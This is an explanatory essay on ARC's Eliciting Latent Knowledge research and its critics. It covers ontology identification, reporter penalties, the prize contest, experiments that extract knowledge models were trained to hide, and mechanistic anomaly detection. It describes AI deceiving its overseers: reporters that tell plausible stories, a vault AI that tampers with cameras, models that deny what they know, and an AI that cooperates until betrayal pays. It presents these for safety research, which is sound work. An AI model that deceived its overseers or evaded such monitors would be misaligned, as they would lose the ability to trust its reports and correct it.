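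A predictor might also use an inner model to plan, for example to decide which calculations to do on scratch paper. Then there may be latent knowledge both in the inner model and in whatever algorithm it runs on the paper. Christiano and colleagues remark that this reduces ELK for the large model to two smaller instances of ELK. Such a reduction is useful only if it eventually reaches a case that someone can solve, which is why they call ontology identification the "base case".

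They have some preliminary ideas for the remainder:

- People could use imitative generalization to find the inner learner, and then apply ELK to it themselves.
- The model could supply a certificate along with each answer, giving evidence that the answer is good.
- A solution might carry over to the inner model without any changes, although they don't find this particularly likely for any of the methods they consider.

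Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that learned optimization will be straightforward once ontology identification is solved, but also plausible that learned optimization contains most of the difficulty. They are therefore unsure whether ontology identification is 50% or 5% of what remains of ELK, and think it would be very hard to tell without a clearer picture of ontology identification. They add in a footnote that their techniques might already be quite close to solving ontology identification, with most of the complications belonging to learned optimization. If so, 5% looks more likely.

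They are sceptical about studying one difficulty while assuming that the other is solved, yet almost all of their own work in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* is on ontology identification. Most of what they write about learned optimization is in an appendix that they tell most readers to skip. They defend this order of work by saying that they find it very easy to work on the base case without thinking about the recursion, and very hard to do the reverse.

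This order is sensible, but something important could still lie between the two problems. Christiano and colleagues can't draw a sharp line between them, since even inference in a Bayes net is a kind of optimization. They considered the title "narrow ontology identification" but chose a new term, partly because they find ontology identification very hard to state precisely as a separate problem. They also concede that ontology identification might be the more productive focus, because ELK is broad enough to bring in many other difficulties.

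Christiano's route to the problem gives another reason for caution. He began with a more ominous failure, in which gradient descent produces a competent agent with its own goals. Ontology identification was the most obvious core difficulty in using imitative generalization to learn what such an agent knows. Its importance therefore depends partly on whether imitative generalization is the right way to deal with such agents.

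### Earlier versions of the problem

Both the problem and its name are older than ARC. The first account that Christiano and colleagues knew of is de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), written at the institute that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It describes an agent whose goal refers to an old model of the world, O₀, and may no longer make sense when the agent adopts a better model, O₁. For example, an agent's goal might be to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms, and the agent might then switch to a quantum theory that doesn't mention atoms.

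De Blanc looks for a map φ from states of the new model to probabilities over states of the old one. If the old utility function is U, the agent can score its new states with U ∘ φ, which means translating first and then applying U. To choose φ, de Blanc requires each model to be able to simulate the other. One can translate a new state into the old model, predict the effect of an action x there, and translate the result back with a second map, φ⁻¹. This should agree as closely as possible with the new model's own prediction:

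φ⁻¹ T₀ˣ φ ≈ T₁ˣ

Here T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ are the two models' probabilities of moving from one state to another after action x. The models should also predict the same sensor readings. The method measures how far apart the predictions are and searches for the maps that bring them closest.

De Blanc tries this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent thinks the corridor has four positions, then learns it has five. The best of ten runs matches the old ends to the new ends and splits the new middle position about evenly between the two old middle ones, so the agent still goes to the right-hand end. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, admits it takes too much computation for large models, and hopes others will find something better.

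MIRI's researchers developed the problem further. Arbital, a website that hosts many explanations of alignment problems by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky, has a page called *Ontology identification problem*. It describes an agent with unlimited computing power that is supposed to make as much diamond as possible. Diamond seems easy to define as carbon atoms that are each bound to four others. The agent considers every program that might predict its sensor readings, but even if the best program contains a detailed model of the world, there is no general rule for finding the diamonds in it. Christiano and colleagues reach a very similar position at the end of their data strategies.

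One proposed fix shows how badly a translation can fail. The designers would allow the agent to consider only worlds made of classical atoms, so that it could always count the diamonds. But the real world obeys quantum mechanics, so the agent would conclude that an enormous computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and controlling its webcam. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the imaginary world that contains the computer.

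The name also spread beyond MIRI. Pärnpuu (2016) wrote a philosophy thesis on the problem at the University of Tartu, titled *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*.

Yudkowsky had already described something like the human simulator too. In Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, one person puts objects in front of an AI's webcam and another presses a button on seeing a strawberry. The developers want the AI to learn what a strawberry is. But "whatever makes this person press the button" fits the data at least as well, and better if the person ever mistakenly presses it for a scarf. An AI that has learned this concept could achieve its goal with a plastic strawberry, or by building a robot to press the button.

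John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, approached the same difficulty through human values in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). People care more about things they infer, such as whether other people are happy, than about the light that reaches their eyes. In the language of Bayes nets, their values are functions of latent variables, the nodes they can't observe. An AI with a better model of the world may not have those nodes. It will predict badly if it uses the human model, but the things people value may be undefined in its own. Wentworth asks which variables in the world, if any, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means. Some may correspond to nothing, as when a person cares about the happiness of ghosts.

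### What ARC added

Christiano and colleagues accept most of this history. They call the pointers problem "essentially equivalent" to ontology identification, say that Yudkowsky's strawberry illustrates essentially the same counterexample as theirs, and think readers who find ELK important should give MIRI's researchers significant credit. Earlier writers often imagined an agent changing its mind about physics, while Christiano and colleagues apply the problem to a model trained by gradient descent. They think this is mostly a difference in framing.

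Breaking a concept into parts can raise new questions about what people value, as Arbital explains. A diamond maximizer that discovers neutrons has to decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon, much as people who learn how brains work may wonder how far to extend their concern for persons to chimpanzees. Christiano and colleagues set such cases aside by restricting themselves to narrow elicitation.

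Some people doubt that the problem can stay narrow. The post *Implications of automated ontology identification* asks what would follow if an AI could learn a complete translation from a limited set of answers to objective questions. If the translation depends on human values, the information about those values must have come from somewhere other than the answers. One reader replied that it came from assuming that there is a true boundary between correct and incorrect answers. This worry is serious for any method that promises to classify every case. It is less serious for Christiano and colleagues, who only ask for correct answers in clear cases, but they then have to hope that clear cases are enough to guide a powerful AI.

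Christiano and colleagues also go further than Yudkowsky on data. They argue that careful labelling wouldn't solve most of the problem, as readers might conclude from Yudkowsky's argument, which relies mainly on mistakes in the labels. The two reporters tie even if every label is correct. Christiano and colleagues extend this point to three more ambitious ways of getting labels, so their contribution is much more than a change of name.

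Their comparison of two specific reporters also makes proposals easier to test, and they apply it to de Blanc's method in a footnote. Suppose someone has tampered with the sensors in situation X so that a person would think it was situation Y. Translating X as Y best satisfies de Blanc's criterion, because it reproduces exactly what the human model would predict. The equivalent in the corridor would be a booth with a screen that shows the right-hand end and responds to every move just as the real corridor would. The agent could stand in the booth and count its goal as achieved. De Blanc tested this precise criterion, but the test contained no deception, so it didn't reveal the flaw.

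Rejecting bad methods quickly doesn't show how to find a good one, and Christiano and colleagues make only a modest claim about finding one. One of their favourite ideas is to look at why a reporter's answers are consistent. The direct translator's answers should be consistent because they reflect structure in the predictor, while the human simulator's should be consistent because it searches for consistent stories. They expect to run into old philosophical questions about what a reason is, but say that having two concrete reporters to tell apart "appears to give a new angle of attack."

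They were more confident about the pace of the work, and were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would be much closer to either solving the problem or understanding what makes it so difficult. At first they had thought the core difficulty was finding any training objective that favours the direct translator over the human simulator. By the time they published, several of their techniques seemed to handle the simplest version of the counterexample, and they were no longer sure there was a fundamental difficulty at all.

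## What came of the narrower problem

Better labels had failed to separate the direct translator from the human simulator, so Christiano and colleagues looked instead at how the two reporters work out their answers. They propose five regularizers, each of which penalizes something that the simulator ought to need more of than the translator does. Training then looks for the reporter with the lowest value of

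error on the training questions + λ × penalty

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. The two reporters tie on the training questions, so the one with the smaller penalty wins, however small λ is.

### When the simpler reporter is the wrong one

The most obvious thing to penalize is the reporter's complexity, roughly the number of bits needed to write it down. A human simulator has to contain the whole human model of the world and a procedure for reasoning with it, while a direct translator only has to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor's net. The translator could be shorter still if developers trained a separate reporter for a single question, such as which places contain diamonds.

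The breaker replies by making the predictor bigger. This doesn't affect the simulator, whose length depends only on the human net, but the translator may have to grow. To answer how many people are in a room, the translator has to be longer if the predictor represents the room as molecules rather than solid objects, and longer still if it represents the room as atoms or fields. Christiano and colleagues don't find this example realistic, but they see no obvious limit to how complicated translation could become. Their Game of Life world shows the same effect more precisely. The translator has to store the pattern of cells that makes up each familiar object, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the patterns. The simulator stores only the rules for how the objects behave, which grow more slowly.

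To illustrate the effect on the penalty with invented numbers, suppose the human simulator takes 10⁹ bits regardless of the predictor, and the direct translator takes 0.01 bits for each of the predictor's N nodes. They are equally long when 0.01 × N = 10⁹, so N = 10¹¹.

| Nodes in the predictor | Direct translator | Human simulator | The penalty favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁹ | 10⁷ bits | 10⁹ bits | the translator |
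| 10¹¹ | 10⁹ bits | 10⁹ bits | neither |
| 10¹³ | 10¹¹ bits | 10⁹ bits | the simulator |

The penalty solves the problem below 10¹¹ nodes. Above that, it is worse than no penalty, because it breaks the tie in favour of the wrong reporter.

Suppose that training a reporter for a single question reduces the translator to 0.0001 bits per node. The simulator still needs the whole human net, so the crossover rises to 10¹³ nodes. The builder has narrowed the problem, since fewer predictors now defeat the method. But the breaker can still name a predictor with 10¹⁴ nodes. To close the problem, the builder would have to show that translation never takes more than 10⁹ bits, or find a penalty that doesn't depend on the predictor's size.

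A developer might be content with a high enough limit. Christiano and colleagues suggest, as a caricature, that a method that fails on Bayes nets with more than 10⁹ parameters might work on a realistic, messy AI with up to 10¹² parameters, because most of the AI's parameters wouldn't belong to a single model of the world. But nobody knows what resources the two reporters would need, so a developer couldn't tell when a system was approaching the limit.

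### Time, order and fit

A human simulator has to reason through the human net to answer even one question, whereas a direct translator can look the answer up, so developers could penalize computation time to favor the translator. The breaker can enlarge the predictor again so that the translator has to check many nodes. But the simulator may slow down too, because it has to do more inference to keep up with a better predictor, while the translator can reuse inference the predictor has already done.

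The breaker must therefore also assume that inference in the human net isn't very hard on the training examples. Some inference is practically impossible, such as reading an encrypted message without the key, but both reporters would fail at it, so it favours neither. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out a clever set of examples that are slow for the simulator and quick for the translator. They found this much more hopeful than their earlier attempts and left the question open.

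Another penalty uses the order of the predictor's computation. The predictor computes the predicted video last, and the simulator needs that video, so developers could penalize each reporter for all the computation behind whatever it reads. Suppose a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and later the screen rips. The translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, but the simulator also needs the later computation that determines whether the viewer will notice.

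The breaker responds with a more careful thief, who tampers with the camera first and takes the diamond only if nobody can find out. After the tampering, it is clear what the viewer will believe but not whether the diamond will be stolen. A reporter that saves computation by stopping at that point will report that the diamond is safe.

Developers could also use the fact that a translator fits only one predictor. For example, the translator might detect a diamond by checking whether the predictor's 38th and 187th nodes are equal, which would give nonsense with almost any other predictor. The simulator works with every predictor that represents videos in the same way, so developers could penalize a reporter by the logarithm of the number of predictors it works with.

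A bad reporter can avoid this penalty by memorizing what the predictor should look like, making a spot check before each answer, and giving nonsense if the check finds a difference. Memorizing takes bits, so the trick helps only if the predictor is short to describe. But a predictor can have a vast number of nodes and still be short to describe, for example if all its atoms obey the same few laws. In the illustration above, if a predictor with 10¹³ nodes can be written down in 10⁷ bits, the simulator and its memorized copy together take 1.01 × 10⁹ bits, while the translator takes 10¹¹. If the predictor took 10¹² bits to write down, the translator could win.

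This leaves the breaker with predictors that are both huge and simple. Christiano and colleagues don't consider even that case fully settled, because a good predictor also has to describe how the world starts out, including all the information it uses about human psychology, and that description can't be short.

### Catching an inconsistent story

The remaining penalty compares a reporter's answers across many situations. Christiano and colleagues describe a case where the vault's AI has a 1% chance of stopping a thief and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that nothing seems to have happened. Some of its plans repeatedly read the same memory location, which can corrupt neighbouring locations and eventually the camera. The predictor accounts for this and gives such plans a 49% chance of tampering. People can see the memory being read but don't know that it matters, so they would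 estimate 1%.

The human simulator starts from the predicted video, which shows a safe diamond about half the time under these plans. When it does, people would find it equally likely that the AI stopped the thief or that it tampered with the camera. The simulator therefore gives a 25% chance that the diamond is safe and a 25% chance of tampering, but almost no chance of both. If the two events were unrelated, both would happen about 6% of the time. The direct translator gives a 1% chance that the diamond is safe and a 49% chance of tampering, with both happening about 0.5% of the time, as expected if they were unrelated. People could penalize the strange negative correlation in the simulator's answers without knowing anything about memory.

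A bad reporter could adjust its answers to hide the correlation, but it would need to compute which way people's expectations are wrong. That seems to require running the whole predictor on many similar cases, which might take longer than translating honestly. The breaker suggests using an intermediate model, perhaps twice the size of the human net, to find people's mistakes. If the predictor is 10¹² times the size of the human net, running the intermediate model many times would still take relatively little compute. Christiano and colleagues describe the general argument against consistency checks as "very far from watertight", and think some check might still give the translator a large advantage.

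Christiano and colleagues also hoped to combine the penalties. Even if training still produced a bad reporter, the penalties might have forced it to do some direct translation internally, mixed with shortcuts that sometimes misfire. Developers could then try to extract the translator with imitative generalization and discard the shortcuts. The researchers put their chance of making the penalties strong enough for this below 50%.

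### A prize for new ideas

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) next held a contest to get help from outsiders. Its announcement, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, acknowledged that ARC had a counterexample to every strategy it had thought of, and offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for a proposal. According to ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, the first round brought in 30 distinct proposals from 25 people, eight of whom shared $70,000.

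The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports that ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, plus 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody had solved ELK. ARC gave a prize if it thought a proposal overcame all the counterexamples it had listed so far, and then described a new counterexample. The number and quality of the entries surprised ARC. Several contained ideas it hadn't seen before, but most explored approaches it had already considered.

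The most popular winning idea was to reward a reporter for being useful to another AI. For example, the other AI might use the reporter's answers to guess what is going on inside the predictor. A true description of the world should help more than a plausible story. However, the reporter could encode information in its choice of words. Entrants tried to prevent this by allowing only short answers and checking them for consistency. ARC replied that the reporter could still hide information in its answers about things nobody has observed, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Developers could avoid questions about the moon, but when tampering is possible, there are always details of the vault that can't be determined from the video.

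Sam Marks won a prize for proposing that the reporter's answers be required to change smoothly. Suppose a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera in one second, then in half a second on the next attempt, and so on until the tenth, when the screen goes up entirely between two frames. Little changes between the ninth attempt and the tenth, so the direct translator gives nearly the same answers for both. The human simulator says the diamond was stolen in the first nine attempts and is safe in the tenth. The requirement works only if similar situations look similar inside the predictor. If the predictor stores its beliefs as sentences, adding the word "not" greatly changes what it believes while barely changing its internal state.

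Other winners proposed training a series of gradually more powerful predictors, each with its own reporter. The first reporter would probably be honest because translation is easy for a simple predictor, and small updates might keep the later ones honest. ARC notes that many machine learning researchers are optimistic for a similar reason. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that starts using a different way of modelling the world, giving it very little weight at first. The reporter then needs a new translation, and it may be simpler to add a human simulator for that part. The resulting reporter could be honest about some facts and dishonest about others, depending on how the predictor stores them.

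Each winning idea forces the breaker to assume something more about the predictor, which is a kind of progress. But in its counterexamples, ARC repeatedly starts from a case where simulating a human is much simpler and faster than translating, as in the bottom row of the table above, and then shows that a slightly modified simulator would also pass the new test. This gives researchers a fairly clear picture of what a solution must overcome, but it doesn't show that no solution exists.

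### Looking for gliders

ARC next tried looking for the reason behind a pattern in the predictor's output, an approach it had already listed as one of its favourites. Christiano explains this approach in a post, using a small puzzle about the Game of Life.

Some scientists observe the grid through two sensors, A and B, which lie on a diagonal 25 cells apart. Each sensor fires when its cell is alive, which happens 0.1% of the time. If the sensors were independent, B would fire 100 steps after A on about 0.0001% of steps, but the scientists see this happen on 0.01% of steps, a hundred times as often. They guess that something travels from A to B, and they call it a glider. They don't know that a glider is a pattern of five live cells, or even that the world consists of cells.

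The trained model predicts the sensor readings well. Internally, it fills a grid at random, with 10% of the cells alive, and then applies the real rules. The puzzle is to find the gliders in that grid by a method that would also work if the model were too complicated to understand.

The scientists look for an argument that explains why the model produces so many A–B patterns. If they treat every cell as independent, they predict no connection between the sensors. A better argument adds one chain of events, in which the five cells of a glider appear near A and nothing blocks the glider before it reaches B. This raises the predicted rate to about 0.004%, 40 times the rate for independent sensors. To test whether a glider caused a new A–B pattern, they check whether those events happened in that case.

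A fuller argument would also include rarer causes. Suppose gliders explain 99.99% of the correlation in training and another pattern, an acorn, explains the remaining 0.01%. The scientists can consider every argument that explains at least 99.9% of the correlation, and count a new case as a glider only if all of those arguments cover it. Some of those arguments leave out acorns, so the scientists reject acorns, but none leave out gliders, because an argument without gliders would explain at most 0.01% of the correlation.

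Unfortunately, the same trick can reject any new case, because every case has some unusual feature, such as a particular combination of cells that are on and off. One can split the argument about gliders into a part for cases with that feature and a part for cases without it. If the feature is rare enough, the part without it explains more than 99.9% of the correlation on its own, but doesn't cover the new case. Christiano hopes to rule out such splits by restricting what counts as an argument.

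Christiano runs into another difficulty with glider guns, patterns that produce a stream of gliders. The original argument relies on gliders forming by chance at the start, so it doesn't cover gliders from a gun. The scientists wanted a glider detector but have built an anomaly detector, which ARC considers useful but not a solution to ELK. Christiano suggests looking for the latest common cause of both sensor readings, which would be the glider itself rather than whatever produced it. He isn't sure this will work.

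The approach also changes what it means to match two models of the world. Christiano once thought of a strawberry as a certain arrangement of atoms. Under the new approach, a strawberry is whatever normally makes redness, seeds and flavour go together, so an exact atomic copy wouldn't count. He first thought this was a bug and later decided it was the right result.

### The forecasts and the outcome

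Since 2021, nobody has found a worst-case solution to ELK or shown that one is impossible, so Christiano's estimate of a 50% chance that one exists can't be scored. He also gave a 25% chance of major progress within a year, enough to qualitatively change ARC's picture of the problem.

Whether ARC made major progress depends on what counts as major. It did change its approach, from penalizing reporters to explaining what the predictor does. But the new approach had its own unsolved problems, including how to recognize an unusual glider in the Game of Life, a toy world with only three rules. It seems fairer to say that the major progress didn't come, which is consistent with the 25% chance it had been given. ARC had also hoped to be much closer to a solution, or to understanding the difficulty, by the end of 2022, and that hope held up less well than the forecast. The contest clarified what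 the difficulty looks like, but ARC didn't turn this into a general argument that ELK is hard. Its later posts are mostly about heuristic explanations, backdoors and rare outputs rather than choosing between two reporters.

### Experiments on models that hide what they know

Other researchers have tried to elicit knowledge from real language models. EleutherAI, a research group with its own ELK project, points out that the usual method is to ask the model. This can fail even without deliberate deception, because language models learn to continue human text and people often write false things.

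An early test was *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), by Alex Mallen and colleagues. Using 12 datasets, they trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained the name Bob. They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a network's internal activity, on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. The models' answers separated true from false better for Alice than for Bob, and the best probe closed 89% of that gap on Bob's prompts, or 75% when his questions were also harder than those used to train the probe.

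This is a reasonable small-scale version of ELK, since the probe must still give correct answers when the model's own answers are wrong. Later researchers built more elaborate tools. Some train a separate decoder to describe a network's activity in words. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains an alternate persona inside the model, so that the persona has direct access to the knowledge it is meant to reveal.

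Meanwhile, researchers made the secrets harder to find. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to play Taboo, describing a secret word without saying it. The word didn't appear in the training data, so the model had to infer it. They recovered the word both by questioning the model and by examining its internal activity.

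Later that year, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One model wrote replies that fitted a female user but claimed not to know the user's gender. The researchers measured how much various techniques helped another AI guess the secret. The best technique in every setting was to write the opening words of the model's reply and let it continue, which requires no access to the model's internals.

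In all these experiments, researchers planted the secret. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and Tran, 2026) instead studied Chinese models that had been through real censorship training. Qwen3 models often give false answers about Falun Gong or the Tiananmen protests, but occasionally answer correctly, so they must know some of the facts. The most reliable ways to get correct answers were giving the model plain text to continue without the chat format, showing it a few examples first, and training it to be honest on general questions. The strongest techniques also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1.

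### Why these successes don't settle ELK

The researchers could grade these experiments because they already knew the secret word, the user's gender, and what had happened at Tiananmen. A reporter that outputs what a well-informed person would believe could therefore get full marks on every test. No number of such successes can distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator, because the two give different answers only to questions whose answers nobody knows.

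The tested models also store the hidden facts in a form that they can put into words. Otherwise, writing the first few words of a model's reply wouldn't be enough to make it reveal a secret. In the hard cases of ontology identification, however, the predictor may contain all the relevant information about the diamond without using the concept of a diamond. In the worst case, the breaker chooses the network, so high scores on a dozen datasets don't rule out a network on which the same probe fails.

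The experiments may still count as a benefit of the theoretical work. Christiano and colleagues argued in 2021 that even an unsuccessful search for a worst-case solution would show practitioners what to measure and give them methods to try. If they had to control a powerful AI at short notice, they would train many reporters with different data and penalties, and treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. They thought methods like this might well work in practice for ontology identification, but would almost certainly break down for large enough models that do learning or planning of their own.

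The theory can guide experiments. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) uses the distinction between the direct translator and the human simulator to motivate a new method. The method trains a language model on evaluators ranging from poorly to well informed and tells the model which kind it is facing. In deployment, the developers ask it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. Several entrants in the Alignment Research Center's contest had proposed something similar, and the center had replied that a model might learn to imitate each evaluator separately. Such a model could then behave badly when asked to answer for an evaluator better than any that could have produced its training data. Researchers can test for this by leaving the best evaluators out of training and checking whether the model's answers match theirs.

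Most of the credit for this belongs to the earlier reduction of alignment to ELK. These experiments test whether researchers can get a model to report its latent knowledge, using facts that people already understand. None of them uses a model with concepts that people lack, so they provide little evidence about whether ontology identification is 50% or 5% of what remains of ELK.

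## From spotting hidden tampering to explaining the network

The glider puzzle was a small version of a plan that Christiano set out in late 2022, in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. The plan, which he developed with his colleague Mark Xu, reduces ELK to mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD), which means flagging an input on which a model's output arises for a different reason than it did in training. MAD requires heuristic explanations of what the network does, so the plan reduces MAD in turn to finding and using those explanations. If the plan worked, developers would only need to find out whether the predictor expects to see a diamond for the usual reason, and wouldn't need a reporter that translates everything the predictor knows.

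### The usual reason for seeing a diamond

Developers start with situations in which the cameras show a diamond and the diamond is in the vault. The predictor accurately forecasts the camera images, which follow a very specific pattern. Millions of pixels together form a diamond, cameras at different angles show it in the same place, and it looks the same from one frame to the next.

One could explain the pattern by saying that the developers trained the predictor to match reality, and real diamonds tend to stay where they are. ARC wants an explanation that refers only to the network's weights and its inputs. If the predictor simulates physics, the explanation might be that the diamond's atoms keep a stable arrangement, so they go on reflecting light in the same way and the cameras go on recording the same image. Call this explanation π. The developers use it as follows:

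1. They find π for the training situations, which contain no tampering.
2. They take a new plan for which the predictor also forecasts a diamond on camera.
3. They check whether π still accounts for the forecast.
4. If it doesn't, they reject the plan, even if nobody knows what would go wrong.

Suppose a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The image stays the same because the thief copied the diamond's appearance, so π no longer explains it, since π relies on the atoms staying in place. If the thief hacks the cameras instead, π fails because the cameras aren't recording light from the diamond. ARC argues that π would fail even for an atom-for-atom replica. Normally the atoms keep their arrangement because small disturbances are too weak to change it, but here a huge disturbance happened to leave identical atoms in the same places.

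Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) should flag only inputs that the model handles in an unusual way, whether or not the inputs themselves look unusual. MAD might also help with deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well in training only because that serves some other goal. If such an AI's accurate and false forecasts come from different mechanisms, developers could flag a false one, shut the system down and retrain it.

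One reader of the post called the approach unfalsifiable. Under the plan, if the predictor knows that the diamond is gone, the usual explanation can't apply. To the reader, this seemed like redefining knowledge and then declaring ELK solved. Christiano replied that every step could fail, as could the idea behind them. A predictor might know that something was wrong even though every good explanation of the training data also covered the new case. But he accepted that the plan's last steps were hard to evaluate before anyone had completed the first ones.

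### Explanations that fall short of proof

ARC doesn't expect anyone to prove that a complicated predictor will keep forecasting stable diamonds. A heuristic explanation can instead treat things as unrelated until someone finds a connection between them. Mathematicians reason this way about prime numbers. Near a million, about 1 number in 13.8 is prime. If whether n is prime were unrelated to whether n + 2 is, both would be prime about 1 time in 190. But n and n + 2 are either both odd or both even, which doubles the estimate to about 1 in 95. Accounting for divisibility by 3 lowers it to about 1 in 127. This argument isn't a proof, but anyone can check the steps, and each new connection improves the estimate. ARC wants a mathematical language in which computers could find and use such arguments about networks.

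In *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, Neyman (2024) gives an example of how an explanation could separate two reasons for the same output. A circuit takes three positive integers, a, b and c, and accepts them if max(a, b) = max(b, c). It usually accepts because b is at least as large as a and c, but it can also accept because a = c.

Suppose the integers are random numbers from 1 to 100. The circuit then accepts 33.8% of the time because b is at least as large as the others, and another 0.5% of the time only because a = c. The usual reason therefore accounts for about 98.6% of acceptances.

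To decide whether a new case is normal, ARC uses the same kind of threshold as in the glider puzzle. Suppose N separate reasons produce a pattern, with probabilities p₁ to p_N. The developers choose a small number ε, larger than the share of the pattern that tampering could explain in training. A set S of reasons is "plausibly good" if

sum of p_k over S ≥ (1 − ε) × (p₁ + … + p_N)

A new case passes only if every plausibly good set accounts for it. In the circuit, if ε is 2%, the usual reason is a plausibly good set by itself. The input (3, 7, 5) passes, but (7, 3, 7) fails because the usual reason doesn't account for it. If ε is 1%, a plausibly good set must contain both reasons, so both inputs pass. The developers therefore need a fairly good idea of how rare tampering was in training.

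A pattern with too many causes can also be a problem. With 200 equally common causes and an ε of 1%, an explanation could omit any one cause and still account for 99.5% of the pattern, so every ordinary case would fail. ARC considers this manageable, since developers can choose a smaller ε if their training data is clean enough.

### Three challenges

In 2022 the plan faced three challenges:

- Researchers had to define what an explanation is. ARC had a working picture but no adequate definition, and was spending about a third of its research on this.
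- They had to show how to detect anomalies with explanations once they had them. This took up another third.
- They had to find explanations for real networks. ARC expected this to be quite difficult and saw a good chance that it would prove impossible, through this plan or any other.

Even someone who can explain a pattern may be unable to tell which reason applies in a given case. For example, a simple test for primes checks whether xⁿ and x leave the same remainder when divided by n. Every prime passes for every whole number x, but so does 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. If mathematicians had no better test, they might know that numbers can pass for two different reasons but have no quick way to tell which one applied. In fact they have fast tests that distinguish primes from numbers like 561. Christiano knew of no case where two clearly distinct mechanisms couldn't be told apart efficiently,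 but he couldn't say why this should be true in general. ARC's follow-up post, *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, takes up that question.

Christiano was optimistic about the plan even though explanations seemed hard to find. He thought that where ARC's ideas for finding them failed, any other approach to ELK would probably fail too. If finding explanations were the only remaining obstacle, ARC would have reduced ELK to "a purely algorithmic problem," which he thought would be an exciting contribution. But this reduction would require solving the first two challenges.

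### When the AI does something new

The detector can raise false alarms in the vault, as it does with glider guns. If nobody attempted a robbery in training, a clever defence is as new as tampering, so the detector may flag both.

One reader thought this would be the typical case. A drug that cures a previously incurable cancer can't work for the normal reason, since no earlier drug has cured it. The reader suggested it might still be possible to ask whether the patient looks healthy on camera for the normal reason.

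As with gliders, ARC proposes looking for the latest common cause of two sensor readings. Suppose the diamond sits on a pressure plate. If the AI stops a thief, the camera and the plate both give normal readings because the diamond is safe, but a thief who tampers with the sensors has to fool each one separately. ARC mostly postponed work on this because its success depends on how explanations turn out to work.

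### A diagram with one node at the bottom

Jacob Hilton, now ARC's vice president of research, drew the whole plan as a diagram in *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (October 2024). The diagram has alignment at the top, with ELK and alignment robustness (a system remaining aligned on unfamiliar inputs) below it. The next level down contains methods that would help with these two, including MAD and low probability estimation, which estimates how often a model does something too rare to appear in samples. All of these methods rely on heuristic explanations.

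An arrow in the diagram is weaker than a reduction because it means only that solving one problem should help solve another. In some places researchers would need to solve every subproblem, and in others one would be enough.

In the comments, Dmitry Vaintrob, who came to AI research from mathematics, said that heuristic explanations were "carrying a lot of weight." He liked the research, but thought that only vague arguments supported making it the foundation for everything else. He compared the diagram to Stephen Wolfram's belief that ideas about cellular automata will explain all of physics. Wolfram can draw arrows from cellular automata to every branch of physics, but that isn't evidence that his theory is right.

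Vaintrob also argued that the diagram conflates several projects. One, which he considered useful, is studying which parts of a system one can treat as independent. Another is finding a principled way to decide which interpretation of a network is more correct. A third is flagging unusual behaviour, which might not require a complete account of that behaviour. He wanted ARC to test its ideas on concrete cases, such as the part of an image network that handles the random texture of a cat's fur. ARC had no guess about which independence assumption would be right there.

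Hilton called this probably the best critique of ARC's agenda he had read since the work on heuristic explanations began, and said his reply didn't fully rebut it. He defended four versions of the approach with decreasing confidence. He was comfortable arguing that explanations should be mathematical, rather than stories people tell about what parts of a network do. He found it promising to judge explanations by how much information they account for. Independence assumptions seemed to him a reasonable best guess, but he didn't think ARC should be committed to them. He thought ARC had focused too much on more specific requirements for explanations.

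Hilton's main argument against stories was that an AI may have concepts for which people have no words. He added that gradient descent, an automatic mathematical procedure, builds networks step by step, so a similar procedure might build explanations of them. He also noted that interpretability research had rarely outperformed simpler methods on practical tasks. Vaintrob thought this was the wrong standard, since by that measure Darwin would have deserved no credit until someone used his ideas to breed better crops.

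Hilton and Vaintrob ended fairly close together, and Hilton pointed to ARC's work on small networks as an attempt to put its ideas into practice. His reply makes a reasonable case for looking for mathematical explanations, but it gives much less reason to think that finding them would solve MAD or ELK, which was the main point Vaintrob disputed.

### What counts as the same reason?

David Matolcsi made a more detailed case against anomaly detection after leaving ARC. In Matolcsi's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), a thief sends a swarm of nanobots to grab the diamond. The AI has never used nanobots before, but it builds its own swarm and shoots down the thief's, and the diamond falls back into place without leaving the vault. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any rule would count this defense as the usual reason and tampering as an unusual one.

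According to Matolcsi, his colleagues agreed that a detector based only on a set of examples would raise false alarms in such cases, but they expected fewer false alarms than he did. He feared it would go off constantly, whenever a thief brought a slightly different drill, while they thought only something more outlandish would trigger it. He wasn't sure the disagreement was even meaningful, because nobody had an algorithm whose alarms they could count.

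The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose an AI has cooperated only because that was the best way to gain power, and one day betrays its developers because betrayal has become better. Matolcsi points out that its reason, broadly described, hasn't changed. If developers describe the usual reason narrowly enough to flag the betrayal, they may also flag many harmless responses to new situations. He never understood why ARC believed a suitable line between the two must exist.

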